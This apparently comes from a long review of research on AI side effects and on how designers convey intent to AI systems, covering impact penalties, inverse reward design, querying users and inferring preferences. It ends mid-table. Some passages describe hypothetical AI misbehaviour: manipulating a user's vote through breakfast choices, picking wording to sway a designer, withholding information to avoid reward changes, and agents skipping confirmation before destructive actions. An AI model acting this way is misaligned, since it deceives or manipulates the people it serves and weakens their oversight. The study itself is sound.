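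They distinguish the cases by the part each effect plays in the task. The open door is only a means of getting to the shop, whereas the intact vase is the reason somebody wanted the rescue. They suggest giving the robot a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The robot would leave alone any effects that follow from the goal and would be free to undo the rest. They have not worked out how to apply the idea to tasks without a distinct goal state.

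A causal graph would classify the door and the vase correctly without anyone having to explain why they differ. It would do less well with a nuclear power plant, which Krakovna and Filan also discussed. A finished plant produces electricity and pollution, both of which follow from the goal. The designer wants to keep the electricity and have the robot clean up the pollution, but the graph doesn't contain that preference. Krakovna considered resetting the baseline whenever the robot completes a task, but called this "a bit hacky" and said she had no good answer.

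### Small changes with grave effects

The door example shows that a penalty can measure damage correctly and still fail to prevent it. In other cases, the penalty measures too little change to prevent the damage. Passing a strong magnet over a hard drive may erase years of photographs without moving the drive or changing how it looks. A penalty on changes to visible objects would be zero. Relative reachability would register the loss only if the robot's model of the world included the data on the drive.

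Krakovna recalled an example from the researcher Stuart Armstrong in which a robot might knock a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Probably nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but somebody may mind a great deal if it is some special kind, even though the movement and the splash are the same. Krakovna was not sure how much she liked the example, but she agreed that a penalty would need some information about human preferences to handle such cases. A detailed physical model could distinguish the two liquids, but it would not include the fact that somebody needed one of them.

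### When every action changes everything

Many real environments are chaotic, meaning that a tiny disturbance can grow until the whole state is different. A robot that crosses a room stirs the air, and the weather some weeks later may differ from what it would have been if the robot had stood still. Lindner and colleagues point out that almost any action would therefore carry a heavy penalty under both inaction baselines.

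Lowering λ does not help much. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that any movement changes the world by 100 units and that breaking a vase adds one more. The robot earns 8 points for taking the route through the vase and 6 for going round it. It will go round only if λ is above 2, but the penalty is then over-restrictive, because the robot would lose more than 200 points by crossing the room and so will not move. The careful route is better than standing still only if λ is below 0.06, and the penalty is then under-restrictive, because breaking the vase adds less than 0.06 points to it.

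The problem is less serious when only unusual actions have chaotic effects, because a robot can clean a house without ever firing a weapon but not without walking. Better prediction makes the problem worse, since a system with a powerful model of physics can foresee differences that a cruder one would miss. Designers could limit this foresight, but the system needs it to avoid doing harm.

They could also give the system a coarser description of the world, as Armstrong and Levinstein recommended. Leaving out individual air molecules would remove many irrelevant differences, but any useful description would still include the weather. Lindner and colleagues note that it usually does not matter if a system changes the weather by moving about, but it would matter if the system caused a hurricane, and both can come from the same chaotic processes.

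Lindner and colleagues also take a more promising idea from Armstrong and Levinstein, which is to compare probabilities instead of single courses of events. The chance of a storm next month is about the same whether or not the robot crosses the room, once one averages over all the other disturbances in the atmosphere. The robot could then walk freely and would lose points only for making a storm more likely. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of nobody who had built such a penalty. It might well solve the problem of chaos, but the plant would still release 2 kg of toxic waste rather than 5 kg of oxygen.

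### The debate of 2019

Researchers argued about many of these problems in 2019, after Turner publicly asked why some of them were pessimistic about impact measures. Oliver Habryka had just recommended a grant for Turner's research, but said he did not expect work on impact measures to bring much progress on the core problems of AI alignment.

One of the replies quoted Rohin Shah, first author of the work on inferring preferences from the state of a room. Shah argued that a measure can hardly be objective (independent of human values), safe (able to prevent every catastrophe) and useful (loose enough for the system to do worthwhile things) at once. Two of these are easy to combine, since a penalty that stops the system from doing anything is objective and safe, and one that hardly restricts it is objective and useful. Shah thought designers of impact measures had concentrated on objectivity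 and safety and said little about usefulness. He expected AUP to block most interesting plans, including the useful ones, and thought that relaxing it enough to allow those would also allow catastrophic plans.

Shah said he had not proved this, and the claim is hard to test because it covers every possible measure. Krakovna's doubts, which she explained on AXRP in 2021, drew on his argument. Turner suspected a similar conflict, though with low confidence. He thought designers might be able to have only two of three things: large effects, no prior description of what the world contains, and few assumptions about values. He still thought a system might do a great deal of good and avoid catastrophe while knowing little about human preferences, if someone gave it a suitable description of the world.

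In the 2019 debate, Krakovna worried most that things nobody cares about, such as heat, air currents and the positions of molecules, would dominate an intent-agnostic measure in the real world. She argued that if designers drew AUP's auxiliary goals at random, most would be preferences for particular arrangements of air molecules. Turner answered that AUP compares what the agent can achieve, not states of the world. He asked what would happen if the agent's only auxiliary goal were to stay switched on. Krakovna agreed that her objection did not apply to that goal, because it was not chosen at random.

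An impact penalty would not penalize a system for moving molecules it cannot perceive. But people have trouble perceiving some things that matter to them, such as poisonous gas in a room, so designers may not want to limit a system to human senses. Krakovna thought that filtering out irrelevant factors automatically would be difficult, and that this difficulty alone might make it impossible for an impact measure to be both useful and independent of values.

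Krakovna was also concerned about butterfly effects. Someone who takes a different route to work may change which people meet and which children are born. People do not usually hold one another responsible for these effects, because nobody can predict them. If a penalty counts butterfly effects, no action has a low impact, but if it ignores them, a system that predicts better than people do can use them to get what it wants. On AXRP, Krakovna discussed an AI that serves Charlie apricots for breakfast, although he wanted biscuits, because this will eventually lead him to vote a certain way. She suggested that designers might discourage such schemes by requiring the AI to act for reasons that people can understand, but she did not know whether this would work.

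Filan, who also took part in the debate, went further. If every useful action changes the future weather and population, a workable impact measure has to describe the world in nearly the same terms that people use to judge it. Supplying those terms might take about as much human input as teaching the system human values, in which case designers could teach it the values and do without the penalty. Filan called this an impression more than a belief, and noted that other competent people disagreed.

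### A lower standard for success

Krakovna replied that arguments of this kind set the wrong standard. An impact measure can include information about values, as long as it is easier to build than a complete account of what people want. She pointed out that a system can learn something about what to leave alone from the state of a room when it arrives, without further human input.

On AXRP, Krakovna proposed describing the world as coarsely as possible while keeping every distinction that people care about. If somebody prefers green vases to red ones, the description has to include colour, but it can leave out the positions of the molecules in the glass. A household robot would probably learn many such features while training on tasks people gave it, and designers could then use those features to define the penalty. She had not tried this and did not know how hard it would be.

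Krakovna's answer to Filan succeeds if finding out which features matter takes much less work than finding out how much they matter and in which direction. The chemical plant example shows that the second kind of information is sometimes necessary. A system that has learned to distinguish toxins from oxygen has the right features, but if it gives both the same weight per kilogram, it will still choose the toxic reaction. Krakovna suggested that designers could also give more weight to the options people value most, but she thought the right features might be enough by themselves.

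Turner defended the penalty by narrowing its purpose. *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* says that impact penalties are meant to prevent catastrophes, and suggests that some critics fault them for failing at things they were never meant to do. Turner separated two aims: stopping a very capable AI from seizing power, and preventing ordinary side effects such as broken vases. He cared mainly about the first, and thought the second was hopeless in a superhuman system unless the first was also achieved.

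Restricting power may need much less information about values. An AI that gains control over money, machines or people becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, so AUP would penalize the gain even if the auxiliary goals had nothing to do with human concerns. For ordinary side effects, though, Turner accepted most of the criticism. Whether a vehicle should run over ten cats or two pigeons depends on how people value cats and pigeons. If an AI breaks a vase on the other side of the planet, its own options hardly change, so AUP would not penalize the damage.

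Wei Dai replied that this lower aim limits the system's uses. If AUP prevents only catastrophes, a system that relies on it may still cause any amount of lesser harm, so it would be unsafe for ordinary jobs such as inventing a better product or helping somebody succeed in life. People would have to reserve it for work that reduces the risk of human extinction, where the benefit might justify smaller harms. Dai also doubted that penalties which avoid side effects in toy models would do so in the real world, because what people count as a side effect is too complicated to capture easily.

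AUP's later success in SafeLife is some evidence against that doubt, since it protected green cells that nobody had listed. But SafeLife is a game, and its levels contain only one kind of thing worth protecting. Dai's point about ordinary jobs does not depend on the results of such tests. Most of the work people want from AI systems is ordinary tasks, and Turner's defence does not claim that a penalty makes a system safe for them.

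Even for catastrophes, the penalty depends on the reward being roughly in proportion to the real benefit. Suppose the designer assigns 1,000 points to production in the chemical plant where 10 would have been right. Stopping the toxic reaction then requires a λ above 500 instead of one above 5. A system can measure the harm correctly and still cause it if its reward overstates the benefit enough. *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* quotes Turner's hope that an impact measure might stop a powerful agent from ruining things "without assuming anything about the objective", and is sceptical about using one this way. One reason for caution may be that choosing any fixed λ means assuming something about how large the rewards in the objective can be.

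Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Turner quoted, questioned whether catastrophes have a larger impact than the behaviour people want. He expected to need AI systems for ambitious work that changes the world a great deal, such as negotiating agreements, improving institutions and coping with rapid technological change. He also thought the world was more likely to go off course over months or years than in a single disaster. In that case, a limit on impact might block this work and still fail to prevent the decline. Christiano thought low impact would be useful if people had agreed not to transform the world with AI and mainly feared doing so by accident, but he considered that situation unlikely.

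### The intent already inside a penalty

In practice, someone has to make several judgements about what matters before any penalty can work, although both sides of the debate often speak of penalties that contain no information about intent.

The choice of baseline is one of these judgements. For a car, where doing nothing is unsafe, Lindner and colleagues suggest that designers could build a baseline from expert knowledge, which would include the experts' view of good driving. Even a rule to leave a tidy room as it is inherits the preferences of the people who arranged the room, although those preferences aren't represented anywhere. In a random toy world, the same rule would contain almost no information about intent.

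Auxiliary goals involve a similar choice. Even when they are drawn at random, somebody has chosen the features over which to draw them, and goals defined over air molecules protect different things from goals defined over furniture. Turner also noted that AUP takes some account of human approval. If people would switch the agent off for doing something they dislike, the action lowers what the agent can expect to achieve, so AUP penalizes it. The agent thus gets information about intent through the off-switch. In Shah's view, the more the method depends on this effect, the weaker the case that it is independent of values.

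The weight λ also expresses a judgement, which Turner and colleagues, quoted by Lindner and colleagues, loosely interpret as the designer's belief about how far the specified reward may be wrong. Lindner and colleagues add that, mathematically, subtracting λ points per unit of change is closely related to maximizing the reward under a fixed limit on change, and a higher λ corresponds to a stricter limit. They conclude that a designer can use λ to communicate constraints to the system. However, a designer cannot communicate very much with a single number. For example, a limit of 3 kg of waste would permit the toxic reaction in the chemical plant and forbid the oxygen one.

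Every usable penalty therefore contains a little information about intent, so it is slightly wrong to say that penalties ignore it. The designer fixes this information in advance and applies it to every task. It is enough to protect a vase in a tidy room, where most large changes are bad, but not to handle the plant, where the system has to know which of two changes is bad.

Adding more information to the penalty reduces these errors but makes it less useful as an independent safeguard. Suppose the designer of the plant does not know that one of the waste products is poisonous. The reward will not account for the poison, and if the same person sets the penalty's weights, the penalty will give it no more weight than oxygen.

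## How a designer can communicate intent to an AI system

An impact penalty cannot steer the system toward the harmless reaction in the chemical plant until someone supplies the fact that one of the waste products is poisonous. A designer who knows this must still get the knowledge into the system's decisions. This communication has four stages. The designer has an intent and expresses it, then the system interprets what the designer expressed and acts on its interpretation.

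The process can fail at any step. The designer of the robot with the box may never have considered whether the vase matters, or may have considered it but forgotten to mention it. If the designer says "be careful", the robot may interpret this as "drive slowly". Even a robot that has correctly inferred that the vase matters may still drive through it, because the reward for speed is larger than the penalty for breaking the vase. Researchers have worked on each of these steps, but most of their methods improve one or two and assume that the others succeed.

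### Testing and correcting the reward

According to Lindner and colleagues, a designer usually writes a reward, watches what the system does with it, corrects what went wrong, and tries again in environments increasingly similar to the one where the system will work. This process mainly helps designers express their intent, but it can also help them discover what their intent is. For example, seeing the system break a vase in a simulation can make a designer think about vases for the first time.

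Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI system that trades financial assets. Its designer can run it on historical data to see how it would have reacted in the past (a backtest), and can give it extreme inputs to see how it might behave in new conditions (a stress test). For the robot with the box, a backtest might use the plans of rooms that people have already furnished, and a stress test might use a room so full of china that the robot would break something on any short route.

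Testing reveals a side effect only if somebody includes the dangerous situation among the tests and recognises the damage. Lindner and colleagues say that testing is often tedious and does not guarantee good behaviour in new situations. They hope that research on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output) and verification (proving that it stays within certain bounds) will help. Either could let a designer anticipate some behaviour without staging every situation. They offer this as a proposal for research and report no experiment in which such tools reduced side effects.

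### Reading the reward as evidence

Even after careful testing, a system may meet situations that the tests did not cover. Normally, a system treats the specified reward as the definition of what it should do. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the system instead treat the reward as evidence of what the designer wants, reliable only in the kinds of situation the designer had in mind.

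In one example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot that has to reach a target. She expects the terrain to be grass and dirt, so she writes a reward for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. Because she never thought of lava, the reward includes no penalty for it, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight into any lava it encounters.

Inverse reward design rests on one assumption, which is that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environment where they test them. In symbols:

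P(specified reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × G)

Here G is the score, under the *intended* reward, of the behaviour that the specified reward produces in the test environment. The number β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. When β is high, the designer almost always picks a reward that works well in the tests. The robot is given the specified reward and uses Bayes' rule to infer the intended one.

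Suppose Alice's intended reward is one of three that differ only in how they treat lava. Driving over a patch of lava loses 10 points under the first, makes no difference under the second, and earns 10 points under the third. Alice's test map has no lava, so the path her specified reward leads to gets the same score under all three, and the robot cannot rule any of them out. The robot can infer that Alice doesn't like grass, because if she did, a reward that kept the robot off grass would have done badly on her test map.

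The robot is now rightly uncertain about the lava, but it still needs a sensible way to act on that uncertainty. The three possible values for lava average zero, the same as a literal reading of the reward, so a robot that maximized its expected reward would still drive in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot draw a sample of reward functions that fit the evidence and choose the path that does best under the least favourable ones. In the example, the robot would treat the lava as a loss of 10 points and go round it if the detour lost fewer.

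Planning for the worst case requires a zero point for measuring losses, since a reward of 5 means little unless it is compared with what the alternatives earn. If the zero point is the starting state, a robot with very strong doubts about the reward will tend to stay where it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got better results when they used typical behaviour on the test map as the zero point. Designers of impact penalties face a similar choice of baseline, so interpreting the reward more cleverly does not fully remove that problem.

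The researchers tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The simulated designer chose the reward on a map that was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The robot was then tested on a new map that was 5% lava, and the researchers counted how many runs touched any lava. When the robot could perceive lava as a separate kind of terrain, it reliably avoided it. In a harder version, the robot perceived each cell only as a list of 50 numbers and had no purpose-built lava detector, but it still did substantially better than a robot that took the reward literally. Both robots did much worse when each cell was first classified as dirt, grass or target. The robot that took the reward literally then had a fairly good chance of meeting lava that the classifier had mistaken for the target. The other robot had to infer the intended reward, and how uncertain to be about it, from behaviour planned on terrain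 that was already classified, which was harder.

A formula simulated Alice throughout, and it made random errors, whereas real designers probably repeat the same kinds of mistake. The method also depends on the designer having looked at the test results. If the robot broke a vase on Alice's test map and she kept the reward because she hadn't noticed, the robot would take this as evidence that she didn't mind.

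Inverse reward design can also be too restrictive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as unfamiliar lava, and they expect that it would have to ask the designer about unfamiliar things. In familiar surroundings, inverse reward design is less restrictive than an impact penalty, because the robot can make large changes if the tests showed that the designer wants them.

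### Asking about the few things that matter

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) presents a way for a robot to find the few questions worth asking, since a robot that asked about every object in the house would be "unbearably tedious to the user". These questions prompt the user to express wishes they would otherwise have left unsaid.

The robot represents its surroundings as features, such as the position of a box or the cleanliness of a carpet. Its instructions allow it to change some features and forbid it to change others. It also leaves unchanged any feature they don't mention. This default is stricter than most impact penalties because no task reward can outweigh it, but the user can lift it for any feature by answering a question.

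Suppose the robot has to reach a light switch and has three possible routes:

- The route over a clean carpet is the shortest and is worth 10 points, but it dirties the carpet.
- The hallway is worth 6 points and changes nothing.
- The route through a closed door is worth 5 points and changes the state of the door.

The robot has no instructions about the carpet or the door, so if it doesn't ask, it takes the hallway. It only needs to ask whether the user minds a dirty carpet. If the user doesn't mind, the robot should cross the carpet, and otherwise it should use the hallway. Asking about the door would be pointless, because the hallway is better than the door route whatever the user says.

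Zhang and colleagues call a feature relevant if the robot's best plan would change it under some possible set of answers. To find the relevant features, the robot first plans as if it could change anything, and notes which features the plan would change. It then makes new plans with various combinations of those features off limits, adds any other features that these plans would change, and repeats this until it finds no new ones. In one example with a carpet, three boxes and three doors, only the carpet, two boxes and one door are relevant. The robot can skip 11 of the 16 combinations of these four features because it can tell that they would lead to plans it has already found.

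Sometimes the user won't answer questions about every relevant feature. Suppose the hallway is longer and worth only 3 points, which makes the door route worth considering, but the user will answer only one question. The robot's score then depends on what it asks and on what the user would allow.

| The user would allow changes to | Robot asks about the carpet | Robot asks about the door |
|---|---|---|
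| Carpet and door | 10 | 5 |
| Carpet only | 10 | 3 |
| Door only | 3 | 5 |
| Neither | 3 | 3 |

The robot's regret is how many points worse off it ends up than if it had asked the other question. Its regret is at most 2 points if it asks about the carpet and at most 7 if it asks about the door. The robot picks the question with the smallest maximum regret, so it asks about the carpet. If the answer is no, it takes the hallway. It may miss a slightly better route, but it doesn't dirty or open anything without permission.

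In a simulated office of 36 cells with ten randomly placed carpets, Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials in which the robot could ask one question about a limited number of carpets. Their method found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, and its running time grew much more slowly than the search's as the number of carpets in the question increased. Its advantage over a simpler greedy method was largest when all ten carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about four. When the robot could ask about nearly all of the relevant carpets, even random questions worked well.

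These results measure how much task reward the robot gains by choosing its questions well. The safety comes from the default rule, so asking useless questions would not make the robot less safe. The rule works only if the robot's list of features includes everything the user cares about, the robot can predict which features its actions will change, and the user answers correctly. In the experiments, the robot had a perfect model of the office and no people took part.

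Asking the user can also help when the robot leaves the front door open on its way to the shop, a case in which the stepwise baseline fails. The user can say whether the door should be closed, so the robot doesn't have to work this out from a baseline. Zhang and colleagues consider doors that the robot may open as long as it closes them again by the end. In their experiments with such doors, the robot asked whether a door and a carpet were off limits. It did not ask whether it could leave the door open, because closing it took only one more step.

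In the 2018 study, the robot always had at least one safe route available. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a follow-up by the same researchers, deals with a robot whose every route changes something it has no instructions about. The robot has to ask questions until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists, and the aim is to ask as few as possible on average.

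### What the state of a room reveals

Answering questions takes time, and Shah and colleagues looked for information about intent that people provide without extra effort. The state in which people leave a room reveals what they want, even if they never tell the robot. The method therefore needs no help from the designer and depends entirely on how the robot interprets what it sees.

Suppose Alice can cross a room by four equally short routes, one of which would break a vase. If she didn't care about the vase and chose a route at random each time, it would have a 3/4 chance of surviving one crossing, but only about a 6% chance of surviving ten. If she did care, it would almost certainly survive all ten. After ten crossings, an intact vase is therefore about 18 times as likely if Alice cares about it as if she doesn't. If the vase stood in a corner where nobody walks, it would survive either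 way, so the robot would learn nothing about whether she cares from seeing it intact.

Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, extends this reasoning to everything the robot can perceive. It looks for the reward function that would best explain the room if Alice had been pursuing it:

P(observed state | Alice's reward) = sum of P(past | Alice's reward) over all pasts that end in the observed state

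A past is a full sequence of actions that Alice could have taken before the robot arrived. The algorithm assumes that she usually, but not always, did what served her best. Once the algorithm has found a reward that makes the observed state likely, the robot adds that reward to the specified one and maximizes the total.

The researchers tested the method in small worlds they had designed to show its strengths and limits. They compared it with two impact penalties, one on any changed feature and one based on relative reachability.

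| Test | Specified reward alone | Penalty on changed features | Relative reachability | Inference from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare a vase near Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Spare a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Pick apples, with no reward for it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Replace the train's battery, with a reward for a running train | Succeeds | Only with a small weight | Only with a small weight | Succeeds |
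| Replace the battery, with no such reward | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Spare a vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The battery tests are the most relevant to the criticism that penalties ignore intent. Nobody can replace a used battery in this world, so both penalties discourage the robot from using one. The robot that reasoned about the past saw that one battery was missing and the train was still running, and concluded that Alice wanted the train to run. It also wrongly concluded that she disliked having batteries around, because the state of the room fitted both explanations. The mistake did no harm here, but it could if the robot had a way to throw batteries out.

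In the last test, the robot broke the distant vase because Alice would never have gone near it, so finding it intact did not show whether she cared about it. The penalties protected the vase because they do not depend on evidence about Alice. The robot also left the vase intact when it did not know where Alice had started, because she might have started somewhere from which the shortest route led through the vase. In that case, the intact vase would suggest that she had deliberately avoided it.

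The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been active. If it assumes too short a time, it remains unsure what she wants. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to leave alone, but it underestimates her interest in active tasks. For example, if it assumes she took a hundred steps to pick two apples, it infers that she has little interest in picking apples.

Shah and colleagues gave the robot an exact model of its world and told it which features to consider, and they describe these assumptions as unrealistic. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with learned models, including one that estimates which actions probably came before a given state. In the MuJoCo physics simulator, the system could reproduce a specific skill after seeing a single state from an expert's performance. This suggests that the method can work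 outside small grids, although copying a skill is a different test from avoiding side effects such as breaking a vase.

A more basic limit is that people want many things to stay as they are without having done anything to preserve them. Shah and colleagues mention oxygen in the atmosphere, which is there despite human activity and not because of it, so a robot that looks for signs of human care would find none. Shah and colleagues think this matters little for household robots but could matter for more capable systems.

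### Learning a side-effect penalty from feedback

A robot may also have to interpret people's reactions to what it does. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) offers a common framework, in which a robot treats different kinds of human behaviour as choices that reveal something about the intended reward. An untrodden carpet, for example, shows that people chose to walk elsewhere. Someone who rewards or punishes a robot is choosing between +1 and −1, but the robot should not treat that number as a literal score. Studies have found that people judge a robot against their expectations, so an owner may praise a clumsy robot for breaking only one vase.

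*A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) uses feedback to teach a deployed robot a penalty for side effects. The penalty is larger for effects that people mind more, and it is kept separate from the task reward. The robot first works out how well it could do the task, then picks the plan with the lowest penalty among those that give up no more than a fixed amount of task reward, called the slack.

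Suppose the quickest way to push a box takes 20 minutes but dirties a rug, and avoiding the rug takes at least 23. If the user allows 3 minutes of slack, the robot keeps the rug clean. With 2 minutes, it crosses the rug but does as little damage as it can within 22 minutes. To set the slack, users only have to decide how much delay they will accept, whereas to set a penalty weight λ they would have to decide how many minutes a clean rug is worth. If the robot knows which actions cause damage, it can also calculate the slack it needs to avoid them by ruling out those actions and measuring how much longer its best plan becomes.

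*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) gives a longer account of the approach and compares several kinds of feedback.

| Feedback from a person | What the robot concludes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An exact penalty for randomly chosen actions | How bad each action is | People can rarely give exact numbers |
| Strict approval | Any action the person rejects is harmful | Mild and severe damage look the same |
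| Lenient approval | Only severely harmful actions are bad | The robot never learns about mild damage |
| Corrections while the robot works | Every action except the person's replacement is harmful | Somebody has to watch all the time |
| Demonstrations of the task | Its own plan is harmful wherever it differs from the person's | The robot learns nothing about places the person did not visit |

The researchers tested these forms of feedback in two simulated worlds. In one, a robot pushed a box across floors that it could damage, and in the other, a car could splash pedestrians by driving through puddles too fast. A simulated person gave the feedback. The robot needed the fewest samples when it learned from corrections. Exact penalties and strict approval greatly reduced the damage after 500 samples. Demonstrations helped, but adding more did not always minimize the damage. When the box could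 not reach its goal without some damage, strict approval worked less well because it didn't show the robot which damage was worse.

They also tried a version of the penalty from Krakovna and colleagues, adapted to measure deviation using what the robot had learned about side effects. With a perfect model of the side effects, this sometimes did about as well as an agent that knew every penalty in advance. With a model learned from feedback, it did poorly regardless of the amount of feedback, although the slack method did well with the same kind of feedback. A weighted sum may therefore be more sensitive than the slack method to errors in what the robot has learned, but the comparison provides little evidence about the original measure, which does not use such information.

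All of this feedback is useful only if the robot can perceive what the person is reacting to. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the floor's surface from the robot's description of its world, the robot became worse at avoiding damage. It could no longer distinguish pushing the box over a rug, which the person objected to, from pushing it over bare floor. The researchers suggest that in such cases people could change the environment instead, for example by removing the rug, and cite studies in which users were generally willing to make small changes like this. Removing the rug works even if the robot cannot detect rugs, but somebody has to foresee the damage or see it happen.

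A robot that relies on feedback may also cause some damage before it learns what to avoid. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore restrict the method to side effects that are undesirable but not dangerous, which would include a dirty rug but not the toxic waste from the chemical plant.

### Training language models to ask

The robots in these studies perceive a fixed list of features. An AI agent built on a language model can follow ordinary instructions such as "don't delete anything from last year," so its user doesn't have to write a reward function. But the user may forget to give such an instruction, so it helps if the agent asks before it acts.

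*Small agents should know what their tools do* describes an attempt to train small language models to check with the user before taking destructive actions. The researchers built a simulated office with 18 tools for handling contacts, a calendar, email and tasks. They labelled a tool as destructive if its effects can't be undone, which includes sending an email, since the recipient will have read it. They instructed the model to propose any destructive action and wait for the user to confirm it, and to ask when it lacked necessary information. Before training, the model broke the confirmation rule 94 times on the main set of test tasks.

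The researchers then trained the models on examples of correct behaviour. The task completion rate of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, rose from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of office task, from 52% to 81% on unfamiliar ones, and from 74% to 83% in an online shop whose tools were not in the training examples. The habit of confirming transferred less well. The models had linked it to the names of particular tools, so they lost much of the habit in the shop. Adding the labels to the descriptions that the models could read helped only a little.

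As a possible explanation for why the models never learned to ask about ambiguous contacts, the paper cites Wang and colleagues (2025), who argue that models trained to predict the next word learn to fill in missing details instead of asking about them. It also cites Qian and colleagues (2024), who trained agents on dialogues in which the agent asks for clarification, and found that models need examples to learn how to handle vague requests. The office experiments fit this, because training the models to avoid bad actions added nothing beyond what they learned from good examples, and good examples improved only the specific behaviour they showed.

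Confirming a deletion is easier for an agent than asking what the user meant. The agent only has to recognise that it is about to use a destructive tool, even if it doesn't suspect a misunderstanding. But before it can ask which of two people called Anna should receive an email, it has to notice that the instruction fits both. The robot in Zhang and colleagues' study can easily identify such gaps because its designers gave it an explicit list of the features its instructions don't cover. A language model has no such list, so it has to recognise from the conversation that something is missing.

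## Whether intent can ever be communicated in full

An agent that overlooks a gap in its instructions will act as if the instructions were complete. Better training may help it overlook fewer gaps, but some researchers argue that no amount of communication could remove every gap. Their argument combines four claims: there are too many considerations to list, designers have no settled intent about cases they never imagined, the same words and behaviour fit many intents, and even a small omission can be disastrous. Defenders of impact penalties can cite all four as reasons for a general rule against change.

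### Too many considerations to list

People had trouble communicating their full intent to one another long before they tried to communicate it to machines. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a specified reward to a contract. A complete contract would set a worker's reward for every action in every possible situation, but economists and legal scholars have long recognised that writing one is usually impossible. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out much of what both sides intend. The buyer does not expect to pay for rotten peas, and neither side expects a delivery if a hurricane has destroyed the crop.

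Most of the reasons contracts are incomplete also apply to rewards. Contract writers cannot think of every situation, and trying to think of more takes time and money. They also leave out things that a court could not observe or verify, much as a reward designer leaves out things that no known technique can teach a system. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that wrong rewards are normal and largely unavoidable, however good the engineering.

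*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates how each condition added to a wish can rule out one disaster and leave others possible. It imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner, who uses a wheelchair, wants to get his mother out of a burning building. The pump doesn't understand language, so he sets it to put as much distance as possible between her and the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

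The request sounds safe because people do not consider plans they would hate. It would never occur to a human rescuer to blow up the building. The owner also wants his mother unhurt and not traumatised, and he would rather the family dog survived. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

Both arguments are strongest when a designer has to write everything down, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also explain how people manage without doing so. A mover whose contract pays per box and does not mention vases will still walk around a vase that is in the way. Courts, customs and shared norms add implied terms to the contract, and a mover who ignores them may have to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed. The same norms excuse the mover from finishing the job if the employer locks the door.

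An AI system could fill the gaps in its reward in the same way if it could predict which actions people would condemn. It would have to learn how a particular community judges actions, because Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider programming in a fixed set of norms as impossible as writing a complete contract. For example, if the boxes contain medical equipment for injured patients, nobody may care about the vase. But if the vase is sacred to those patients, they may believe that breaking it will make them worse. This was a proposal for research in 2018. Developers have since trained language models on enormous amounts of text in which people blame and excuse one another, so these models may already be able to supply many implied terms, including the one against breaking vases.

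Designers therefore don't have to list what everyone expects, which makes it less important that nobody can list everything. They still have to mention unusual wishes, such as an owner's wish to keep a cracked vase that most people would throw away. A system that can predict disapproval also may not act to avoid it. In a note added to his essay in May 2024, Yudkowsky denies having argued that a superintelligent machine would struggle to understand human values. His point was about how much information has to get into the machine's goals. Wages and a conscience give a human mover reasons to avoid actions that people would condemn, but a designer has to give an AI system some reason to avoid them.

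### Cases that nobody has thought about

Designers cannot communicate an intent they do not have. Yudkowsky asks whether it would be acceptable to save the mother at the cost of the dog's life, or of every existing copy of a piece by Bach. Few people have considered either question. Most would answer the one about the dog immediately, so in a sense they already had an intent that nobody had asked about. Many may have no view on the one about Bach until they work one out.

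The answer may also depend on how somebody asks. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites several findings of this kind. Changing the order of the questions in a survey can change how people describe their own values. In experiments on a puzzle about risky choices, some participants said which choice was rational, then contradicted themselves after hearing an argument for one of the answers. A system that had recorded their first answer as their intent would have been wrong after they heard the argument.

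The usual reply is that designers can form an intent when the question arises, as long as the system asks. People often do this with contracts. Parties who expect to learn more later may deliberately leave a gap in a contract, planning to renegotiate or to let a judge with better information fill it. Similarly, a designer who is asked during a flood whether a robot may break down a door only has to think about the flood, instead of imagining every fire, flood and lost key in advance.

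Asking people works well when there is time and the answer does not depend much on the wording. In a burning building, there may be no time. On questions where people are easily swayed, a system that benefits from a particular answer could look for the wording most likely to produce it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield similarly worry that if a more advanced robot predicts that its designer may rewrite its reward, it may withhold information to keep the reward it has.

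### Behaviour that fits many intents

Even a designer with a settled intent can provide only indirect evidence of it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. Her choice doesn't show whether she enjoys vegetables, in which case the assistant should cook them more often, or dislikes them and eats them for her health, in which case it should look for a healthier ice cream.

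One might expect the assistant to find out by watching Alice for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that no amount of watching is enough unless the observer also assumes something about how people make mistakes. They describe a person with two components. The reward function R represents what the person wants. The planner p turns those wants into behaviour, and it includes all the person's reasoning, habits and errors. The behaviour π is the result:

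π = p(R)

The observer sees only π. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Suppose Alice always walks round a vase.

| What Alice wants | How she plans | What she does |
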